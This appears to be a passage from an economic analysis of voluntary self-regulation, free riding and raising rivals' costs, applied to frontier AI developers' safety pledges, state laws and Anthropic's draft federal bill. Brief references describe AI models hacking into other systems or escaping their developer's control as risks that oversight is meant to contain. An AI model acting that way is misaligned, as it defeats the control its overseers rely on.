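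*Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)* includes an experiment in which AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a technology company whose largest model they had come to believe was capable of experience. Some heard that the company had safeguards against painful experiences, some heard that it had none, and the rest heard nothing about safeguards. Among the public, 60% of those who heard that there were no safeguards chose one of the two answers at one end of a scale from support to opposition, compared with 30% of those who heard that there were safeguards and 34% of those who heard nothing. People may have already assumed that a company would have safeguards, which would explain why their answers changed much only when they heard that there were none. However, they answered as imagined employees, not as citizens deciding whether to demand a law.

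## Free riding and broken promises

In the surveys where voluntary standards weakened support for a law, they weakened it most when every company took part, but an industry can rarely count on full participation. When an industry avoids a mandate, all its firms benefit, including those that did nothing to help, but each firm pays for its own compliance with the voluntary standards. A firm therefore does best by free riding, the economists' term for benefiting from competitors' compliance without complying itself.

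### When a firm will do its share

Maxwell and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that firms that cannot coordinate can still preempt a mandate, but only over a narrower range of organising costs than firms that decide together. Each firm will contribute only if people would start a campaign without its contribution.

In the earlier pollution example, a fight over a mandate costs the industry 46, including 10 for lobbying, so firms that decide together will volunteer up to 6.8 units of abatement. Suppose the industry has ten equal firms that each bear a tenth of these costs, and that a mandate adds the same amount of abatement at every firm. If all ten volunteer 6.8 units, each pays 4.6. If one volunteers nothing, people campaign for a law. But because the other nine have already cleaned up, the law adds only about 2.9 units, and the firm that held out pays about 1.9, including its share of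 the lobbying. Every firm would rather hold out, so none can rely on the others to meet the standard.

A less demanding standard can last. With a standard of 4.9 units, a firm pays 2.4 if it takes part and slightly more if it holds out, because its competitors have done less to weaken the law that would follow.

| How firms decide | Most abatement each will volunteer | Lowest political cost to consumers at which firms can preempt |
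|---|---|---|
| Together | 6.8 | 5 |
| Separately, two firms | 5.6 | 9 |
| Separately, ten firms | 4.9 | 12 |

In all three cases, the range ends at 42, where consumers are blockaded.

Firms acting separately may fail to preempt regulation even when they could. If each of the ten expects the other nine to do nothing, it will do nothing too, because its restraint alone would not prevent the campaign. A meeting where firms learn one another's intentions could therefore change the outcome even if it produced no enforceable agreement.

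The model also assumes that firms know exactly how much restraint will keep people from pushing for a law. A real firm can only guess whether its contribution will be decisive, and the less likely that seems, the less reason it has to contribute. Some of the surveys suggest that public demand for a law falls sharply only when the last few firms join. If so, each firm's contribution is nearly decisive, but a single firm that refuses to join can also waste the efforts of all the others.

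Industries with many firms do not necessarily preempt regulation less. Maxwell and colleagues point out that the number of firms also affects how hard both sides would lobby, and so how much restraint is needed to prevent a campaign. They cite Arora and Cason's study of the 33/50 programme, which found voluntary abatement more likely in industries not dominated by a few firms. But companies had other reasons to join that programme, including the hope of fewer inspections.

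Free riding is a greater problem in preemptive self-regulation than in older models of established companies keeping newcomers out of a market. In those models, companies tend to do too much to deter newcomers, because each one also earns something from the extra output or quality it uses to do so. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a firm gets no private return from restraint.

### Responsible Care

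In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had suffered, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at one company hurt the reputations of more careful companies too.

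The association made the programme a condition of membership. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association did not require outsiders to check the assessments, and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

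Some evidence suggests that preemption was among the aims. The association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation, and the researcher Givel later used its confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off new rules. Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that they came from industries the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Nash also observed that firms could get many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

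King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, 130 of which were members in 1990. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. A large enough firm may find restraint worthwhile even if others free ride. But members also polluted more than comparable firms, and they may have joined for advice on how to improve or for the respectability membership brought. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems that can accompany free riding. Adverse selection occurs when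 the worst performers are the most eager to join, and moral hazard occurs when firms make less effort once they have joined.

After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The difference was statistically significant in King and Lenox's main estimates but disappeared when they allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it provides little evidence about long-standing members. In a separate comparison of the years before and after the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done most to improve firms that had not joined, perhaps by focusing attention on them.

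Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and did more to correct for differences between firms that joined and those that didn't. From 1990 to 2000, members' average air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for non-members. But members' plants were larger and dirtier to begin with, so this simple comparison makes the programme look more effective than it was.

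To separate the effect of membership from such differences, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied partly on conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme may become cheaper for the company, but its plant in Louisiana should not become cleaner as a direct result. This approach questionably assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it much cheaper to reduce pollution at another. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as past membership.

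The researchers found no statistically significant effect of membership. Their 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. In several versions of the analysis, membership increased pollution by 7% to 9%, which is more than the average plant's annual reduction of 6%. When they let the effect vary between plants, they found significant reductions at only about 1% of participating plants. They also found no sign that the programme reduced pollution when they measured it in other ways.

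The two studies give stronger evidence that membership did not make plants cleaner than that it made them dirtier. Neither shows whether the programme met one of its aims, making accidents less likely, and neither measures its political effect. Legislators who saw only a long list of members might have been reassured even if the members had changed nothing. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

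### Penalties, audits and large buyers

A penalty can make the more demanding standard possible. In the ten-firm example, a firm saves about 2.7 by abandoning the standard of 6.8 units, so a penalty of more than 2.7 would deter it. If auditors catch only half the offenders, the penalty has to be twice as large. Audits without penalties can still help, because campaigners, journalists and regulators can use the results to identify which firms to pursue.

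King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to deal with than Responsible Care, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Its success therefore depended partly on a regulator with the power to close plants.

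King and Lenox conclude that penalties may need to come from informed outsiders, who have less reason than a trade association to protect its members or use the rules against a competitor. But outsiders need information to judge firms, and many industries have nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory, on which King and Lenox's own study depended. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) also identified collective action problems with the programme in Australia and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry.

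The American association eventually changed its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to the critical research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Most of the evidence on pollution predates these changes.

A large customer can discourage free riding by buying only from firms that meet a standard. A firm that free rides then loses sales, even though it still benefits from the absence of a law. Responsible Care had the beginnings of such a system, since its codes required members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers. King and Lenox planned to study whether this changed how members managed their supply chains. Pressure from a buyer will help only if the buyer can check compliance and is willing to pay a higher price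 or lose a supplier.

### The risk of agreeing to restraint

Firms can preempt regulation more effectively if they decide together, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. In the United States, they may not agree to raise prices or restrict sales. As far as Maxwell and colleagues knew in 1998, firms could still agree to pollute less, and the EPA had held conferences to encourage joint action under the 33/50 programme.

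The two kinds of agreement can overlap. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, abatement makes each unit more expensive to produce, so firms sell less at a higher price. Their recommendation to let firms coordinate on pollution therefore depends on cleaner production being worth the higher price to consumers. Antitrust rules also often restrict how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint standard. An industry may therefore be free to announce an ambitious standard but not to impose the penalties that would make it work.

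An agreement to develop AI more slowly is probably harder to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to pollute less, because customers would get better products later. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and another developer, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

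The lawsuit does not prove that the companies broke the law, or even that they had an agreement. But the prospect of such suits gives developers a reason to avoid making detailed promises to one another, the kind most likely to prevent free riding. Asking for a law together is legally less risky, because American courts have generally protected competitors from antitrust claims over joint lobbying since the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight.

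### Promises by frontier developers

Frontier developers are few and their main safety promises are public, so their record is a useful test of whether voluntary restraint lasts. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it adds safeguards when its models reach specified levels of capability. It revised the policy in February 2026 and says the new version reflects its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk.

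The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the same revision as a "walk-back on pause commitments" and recommends that the company reverse it. The institute's July review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to specified danger levels, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

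The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. Seven experts graded nine companies for its review, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades depend on the panel's standards, but anyone can check the changes to published pledges by comparing versions.

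Conditional pledges fit the logic of Proposition 2. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and if they continue, its pause may not prevent either the danger or a law. A company risks less by promising to pause if others do, and this could work if every company made the same promise and could check that the others kept it. But if each company waits for another to stop first, none will. The companies may also have concluded that their original pledges were badly designed, which is closer to Anthropic's explanation.

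Whatever the reason, the revisions show that the original pledges were not binding in the sense Maxwell and colleagues' model requires. A company that rewrites its own policy may still damage its reputation.

After the review, the developers made new promises. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, submit to outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review their progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding."

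The promises have since become more specific. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. These deadlines will make failure easier to see, but *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the consequences, if any, for missing them are unknown.

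LaCasse's article also covers the Dumfries House Principles, which developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The ten principles include commitments to human control and to AI that is safe and honest by design. It is unclear whether they bind the companies. Principles this general are easy for competitors to sign together, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken them.

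### The laws that passed anyway

Three American states passed laws on frontier AI while developers were making and revising these promises. The news site The Paypers outlined all three laws in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the audits in the Illinois law when the governor signed it in July.

| Measure | Takes effect | Main content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | September 2023, revised February 2026 | Safeguards that increase with a model's capabilities | None of its own; the company can revise it |
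| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | State law |
| Joint Commitment | September 2026 | Internal controls, outside assessment, review by a board committee | No announced penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Ten general principles | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | State law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
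| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | State law |

Voluntary promises did not prevent every mandate, but strategic preemption can also make a mandate milder. The laws' main requirements are consistent with that, and legislators might have demanded more without the promises. The laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, as leading developers were already doing voluntarily, and to report incidents and submit to audits.

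Without the developers' frameworks, legislators might also have demanded less. The frameworks gave them a model to copy and showed that compliance was affordable, much as a firm that adopts a clean technology early can reveal its cost in Denicolò's theory. Or legislators may have started with disclosure because they did not yet know what else to require. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need legislative evidence, such as earlier drafts of the bills and legislators' reasons for weakening them.

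Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, so California could not have passed its law in response. Illinois acted later, but nothing in the record connects its law to the revision. The California mandate may instead have influenced the revision, though competition could explain it equally well. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and it kept the scaling policy as a statement of what it considers best practice. A voluntary pledge cannot prevent a law that has already passed, though it may still help to prevent a stricter one.

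There is still no comparable federal law, but this is weak evidence that preemption worked. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so there might have been no law even without the companies' promises. The Joint Commitment resembles the American climate programmes that governments offered when they could not pass a law. Firms could still have signed it to preempt legislation by a later Congress. LaCasse expects new debates over AI safety in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and reports that Bill Gates has called for legislation and a dedicated AI regulator.

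The next few months should provide better evidence. The theory would gain support if legislators dropped a bill and cited the companies' audits as the reason, as the GAO cited the derivatives dealers' rules. If a company misses its deadlines and Congress does not react, the threat of a law was probably weak. A major accident could lead to a law no matter what the companies had done, and would make it harder to judge what their promises had achieved.

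The promises also leave out important competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and the French developer Mistral had not published full safety frameworks. Promises from American companies may satisfy American legislators, but a developer deciding whether to pause has to consider all its rivals.

### Asking for a law

If every developer would prefer a slower or safer race but none wants to slow down alone, each struggles to keep a promise to pause and may want a law that applies to them all. Such a law can give them what they want by serving as a commitment device, which binds firms to a choice they would otherwise abandon.

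Suppose six developers can each take a precaution that costs 3. Each precaution makes a disaster that would harm the whole industry less likely, which is worth 1 to every developer. A developer that acts alone loses 2. If all six act, each gains 6 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 3. But a developer that holds out while the other five act gains 5, so all six are tempted to hold out. A law that binds all of them would make each better off by 3. They would all still prefer it to no law even if it added paperwork costing each of them 1.

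In this example, what companies gain from a law depends on how many of them it covers. If a law had no paperwork cost but bound only four of the six companies, those four would each have a net gain of 1, while the other two would each gain 4 without doing anything. If it bound only two, both of those would lose. A state or national law that does not reach foreign competitors may therefore disappoint the companies that asked for it, even if they sincerely wanted restraint.

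These developers want the mandate because voluntary restraint has failed, whereas firms in the models of preemption want to avoid one. A company could have both motives if it hoped a moderate law would bind its competitors and prevent a ban.

Some developers have made proposals that fit this reasoning. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Testing could be voluntary at first but might later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Compulsory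 testing would deal with free riding because developers could no longer opt out.

Support for regulation in general is poor evidence of this motive, because it requires little of a company and may improve its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring messages about safety that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. A developer that wants a law to bind everyone should support the parts that would make it effective, such as independent audits, real penalties and coverage of all serious competitors, even when they constrain its own plans. A developer might also support a demanding law because compliance would cost its rivals more, so its position on individual provisions is better evidence of its motive than its support for the law as a whole.

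## Raising rivals' costs and the incumbent's advantage

Supporting a law because it will cost competitors more is one way to raise rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing. A predatory firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out, hoping to recover the money later, and it loses money faster than they do because it sells the most. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not take these losses. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the firm can charge more or sell more right away, even if no one leaves the market.

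Their examples include persuading suppliers to boycott a competitor and obtaining a compulsory product standard that the firm already meets. In another example, a single wage agreement covered all the mines in the American coal industry. Higher wages hurt the small companies most because they relied more on labour and less on machinery than the large ones did.

### When a costly rule pays the leader

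The model has one dominant firm, the leader, which sets the price, and a competitive fringe of small firms that take the price as given. Each fringe firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price, and the leader supplies the remaining demand. A rule that raises everyone's costs increases the leader's profit if the price the leader can charge at its original output rises by more than its average cost. The leader may gain even more by changing its output.

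Suppose customers buy 1,000 units at a price of $100, of which the leader sells 600 and the fringe 400. For each $1 increase in price, customers buy 5 fewer units and the fringe offers 4 more. A rule adds $9 to the fringe's cost per unit. If the price rises by $4, customers buy 20 fewer units. The fringe is $5 worse off on each unit, so it also produces 20 fewer. The leader can still sell 600 units, so it gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost.

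The general formula comes from the leader's sales, x, which equal demand minus fringe supply:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here p is the price and a is the strictness of the rule. If x stays the same while a rises slightly, demand and fringe supply must change by the same amount:

D_p Δp = S_p Δp + S_a Δa

The subscripts show how fast each quantity changes with p or a. Solving for the price rise gives

Δp = S_a Δa / (D_p − S_p)

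The rule raises the fringe's marginal cost by ΔMC = −S_a Δa / S_p, which is the price rise that would keep fringe output unchanged. Substituting this gives Δp = ΔMC / (1 − D_p/S_p). The last step is to replace the slopes with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. With ε for demand (ignoring its minus sign), ε_s for fringe supply and σ for the leader's market share, the result is

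Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s))

In the example, ε is 0.5, ε_s is 1 and σ is 0.6, so the price rises by 9/2.25 = $4.

| Change to the example | Price rise when fringe costs rise by $9 |
|---|---|
| None | $4.00 |
| Customers do not react to price (ε = 0) | $9.00 |
| Customers react four times as strongly (ε = 2) | $1.50 |
| Leader has 90% of the market (σ = 0.9) | $1.50 |
| Fringe supply is three times as responsive (ε_s = 3) | $6.35 |

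Raising rivals' costs gives a leader with 90% of the market a small price rise, because its smaller rivals have little output to withdraw. The leader also gains little if customers readily stop buying when the price rises.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that a rule that raises rivals' costs can increase their profits, though customers usually lose. Suppose customers buy 11 − p units at a price of p dollars, the leader produces at no cost, and small firms can produce any amount for $1 a unit. The leader charges $1 and sells 10 units, and the small firms sell nothing. A rule then makes each further unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, so that they supply only p − 1 units. The leader now does best to charge $3. It sells 6 units and earns $18 instead of $10, while the small firms sell 2 units at a profit. In this case the rule works more like a price-fixing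 agreement than an attack on rivals.

### Paying for a rule

A leader that would gain from a rule still has to get it adopted, and its rivals may lobby against it. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) considers a contest in which each side will spend up to the amount it stands to gain or lose. The leader then wins only if it gains more than its rivals lose.

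In the first example, the fringe loses about $1,950. The leader gains $2,400 from the higher price, minus its own compliance costs. It profits from the rule if its average cost rises by less than $4, but it can outbid the fringe only if the increase is below about $0.75. Customers lose nearly $4,000, more than the leader gains, but they don't affect the result because the model assumes, much as Stigler did, that they are too scattered to organise.

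Rules that burden firms not yet in the market are the easiest to obtain. An established rival has already spent money it cannot recover on equipment, and it will fight to protect what that equipment earns. A potential entrant has less to lose, yet keeping it out helps the leader as much as shrinking an existing rival by the same amount. The entrant's average cost matters as well as its marginal cost, because it is still deciding whether to enter.

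A rule that profits the leader may also correct a real harm. Salop and colleagues therefore offer their model as a way to reject the charge of self-interest. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to profit the leader, the leader must have another reason for supporting it. Showing that a rule could do so does not establish why its supporters favor it.

### Fixed compliance costs

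Many compliance costs, such as those for lawyers, tests and reports, depend little on how much a firm sells. A $20 million compliance programme would take 0.04% of a year's revenue at a company with annual sales of $50 billion, but 4% at one with sales of $500 million.

This helps the larger company only if the cost makes other firms leave the market or stay out of it. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so small firms that stay in business produce as much as before. If no firms leave or stay out, the price stays the same and the larger company has lost $20 million.

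*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit from raising its rivals' fixed costs even if its own rise by the same amount. Suppose customers buy 100 − p million units at a price of $p, each firm chooses its output given what the others produce, and the only costs are fixed. Before fixed costs, each firm earns $2,500 million if it is alone, $1,111 million with one rival, $625 million with two, and $400 million with three.

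| Fixed cost per firm ($ million) | Firms that can survive | Profit of each ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 125 |
| 600 | 3 | 25 |
| 630 | 2 | 481 |
| 1,120 | 1 | 1,380 |

Raising each firm's costs from 500 to 600 hurts all three firms. At 630, the market can support only two, and each earns almost four times what it did at the start. A firm that lobbies for costly rules therefore takes a risk, because it earns less if its rivals stay in the market.

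The firms in this example are identical, so any of them could be the one to leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals would expect the firm that pushed for the higher cost to stay, because it would otherwise have had no reason to push. They also show that a firm can use fixed costs to exclude a somewhat more efficient rival. Customers then lose both the competition and the cheaper producer.

### Firm size and the burden of regulation

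The best evidence that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones is *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla 2023), which covers US federal rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety from 1970 to 2018. The average cost was $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by about 1.5% at small firms and rose by about 1.4% at large ones, compared with firms of the other size in the same state and industry. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on industry concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend explains the result.

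The cost figures are less certain than they appear. Singla found exact annual estimates for only 400 major rules and used machine learning to extract costs for the rest. The estimates come from the agencies that wrote the rules. Small firms faced lower costs than large ones until the early 2000s, so regulation does not inevitably burden small firms more.

Singla also studied companies' comments on proposed rules and found that large firms opposed regulation on average but supported rules that hurt small firms. Macedoni and Weinberger found a similar pattern in more than 20,000 US lobbying reports. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support a restrictive rule than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The link between sales and support was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. Firms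 with a lot of capital for their size tended to oppose regulation, perhaps because they would have to refit expensive equipment.

Their leading example is tobacco. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over the industry. Smaller makers fought it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." Macedoni and Weinberger expect firms of every size to resist a cost on each unit sold, such as a cigarette tax, when it is the same for everyone. But in Salop and Scheffman's model, a leader can profit from a per-unit cost that falls more heavily on its rivals.

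Research on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, also found that small firms lost ground. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg reported that websites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors and tended to drop the smaller ones, which raised concentration among vendors by about 17%. Most of this change had faded by the end of the year. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. But some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that the law was meant to protect, in which case their disappearance would be a sign that it worked.

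Other evidence suggests that mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* describes a study by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic in which compliance costs were nearly 40% higher for firms with around 500 employees than for small or large firms. According to a Cato Institute brief on the same research, the researchers measured compliance through labour and equipment, using data on the tasks that different occupations perform. One explanation is that growing firms lose the exemptions and lighter treatment that many rules give small firms before they are large enough to spread fixed costs over more business.

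The two results may differ because Singla used agencies' estimates of what rules would cost, while Trebbi and colleagues estimated what firms spent on complying. Neither figure includes companies that a rule kept from opening, and those are the rivals an established firm can exclude most cheaply.

### Avoiding a mandate and seeking one

Self-regulation meant to preempt a mandate succeeds if no law passes, but a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs usually needs a law, because a standard that it alone follows raises only its own costs. Large customers can sometimes have the same effect as a law by buying only from suppliers that meet the firm's standard. A model welfare commitment could likewise raise other developers' costs only if a law or major customers imposed it on them.

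The six developers in the earlier example have a third motive for supporting a law. They want it to bind them all to a precaution that none will take alone. Each motive leads a firm to want different provisions.

| What the firm wants | Law it prefers | View of exempting small rivals | View of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid a strict mandate | None, or a mild one | Matters little | Prefers it weak |
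| To burden its rivals | One that costs them more than itself | Opposed | Wants it strict for rivals |
| To bind all firms to restraint | One that covers every serious competitor | Acceptable if they pose little danger | Wants it strict for everyone, including itself |

A firm can also pursue the first two aims in sequence. In the first example, suppose a safety standard would add $5 to the leader's average cost and $9 to the fringe's marginal cost. The leader would oppose a law imposing the standard, since the price would rise by only $4. But suppose the leader has already adopted it to head off something stricter, to please customers or out of conviction. If the leader cannot reverse that decision, the law adds nothing to its costs and still raises the price by $4, so it now has a reason to support the law.

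The leader need not have planned to seek the law when it adopted the standard. Doing both leaves it $1 a unit worse off than if neither had happened, and would be profitable only if the standard cost the leader less than $4 a unit. If the leader could easily drop the standard, it would do better to save the $5 and oppose the law.

Restraint also makes firms fight harder against going further, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. An early adopter should therefore support a law that matches its current practice and resist one that exceeds it. Arco's support for California's fuel rules fits the first part of this prediction.

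### The capture charge against Anthropic

Anthropic's record resembles this sequence. The company publishes its own safety policy and, according to its policy page, has advocated laws that require similar transparency, including those in California, New York and Illinois. A firm might do this to burden its rivals or because it believes all firms should follow its practice.

Critics call such lobbying regulatory capture, meaning that an industry or firm bends regulation to its own benefit. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* applies the argument about fixed costs to technology companies that urge regulation of AI. In October 2026, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, by the Chinese journalist 陈, made the charge against a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. It argued that existing companies could adapt to the bill's rules most cheaply, while latecomers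 would have to buy a very expensive "ticket" to enter the market.

Anthropic mainly replies that the laws it supports cover only the largest developers. California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they are among the company's most important customers. Anthropic (2026) repeated the denial when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

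The company's proposals for federal law have a similar limit. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By 陈's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently qualify.

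Such an exemption reverses the effect in Salop and Scheffman's model. If the rules raise the leader's costs but not those of its smaller rivals, the price does not rise and the leader loses. A company that wanted to burden today's start-ups would have opposed the exemption, so Anthropic's support for it is good evidence against that version of the charge.

The "ticket" argument concerns start-ups that grow. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue would suddenly have to pay for compliance, and research on mid-sized firms suggests this can be a difficult stage. But a newcomer that qualifies through its spending already puts more than $1 billion a year into research and development, so the $20 million programme in the earlier example would add at most 2%. At this scale, the cost of paperwork and testing is unlikely to decide who enters. A rule that delayed a newcomer's first model by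 several months could matter much more.

The limits may also change. In its framework, Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. This makes sense as a safety measure, but it could cover small developers that the current limits exempt.

Anthropic might instead hope to burden its large competitors, which may have less of the required work already in place. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the company disagreed with other large technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal to require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The disagreement counts against the idea that established developers are jointly seeking rules to keep others out. It would fit an attempt by Anthropic to burden its peers, but companies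 of that size would be very unlikely to leave the market over the cost of an evaluation. Anthropic would benefit mainly if the evaluations slowed its competitors' releases more than its own.

Company size does not explain Anthropic's position well either. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), published in December, carries a Chinese translation of a post in which Amodei recalls the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill. Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, sought amendments and gave the bill cautious support, while much larger companies strongly opposed it. Macedoni and Weinberger's results suggest the opposite pattern, but they describe an average across many industries, and one company can easily differ from it.

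Amodei also writes that he read public choice economics, a field that grew partly out of Stigler's work, to see whether the charge had merit. He concluded that capture occurs in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes basically no sense. He is not a neutral judge, and he acknowledges that the company has biases.

### The 2026 draft bill

The draft bill that Politico published in October 2026 drew nearly the opposite complaint, that it was too weak. As Stanciuc (2026) describes the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce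 Department would have to make its case to a federal court. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Under the bill, independent evaluators would check the models, but they would need no licence, and the developers could pay them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes a lawyer's warning that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, and argues that the bill could forestall stronger regulation. The main rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards for evaluators and would make dangerous models easier to block.

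If these criticisms are right, the draft would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs. Cheap audits would burden newcomers little, and the government could rarely use its power to stop a competitor's model. The draft would be more useful for avoiding a strict mandate, because a developer could accept modest federal duties in exchange for protection from tougher state laws and from officials acting on their own. The bill could be both too weak and too expensive for newcomers only if its modest duties still cost enough to keep them out.

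The critics' strongest evidence is the difference between the draft and what Anthropic had proposed in public. In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures recommended there. It also warned that companies might shop for lenient evaluators and suggested exploring evaluator licences.

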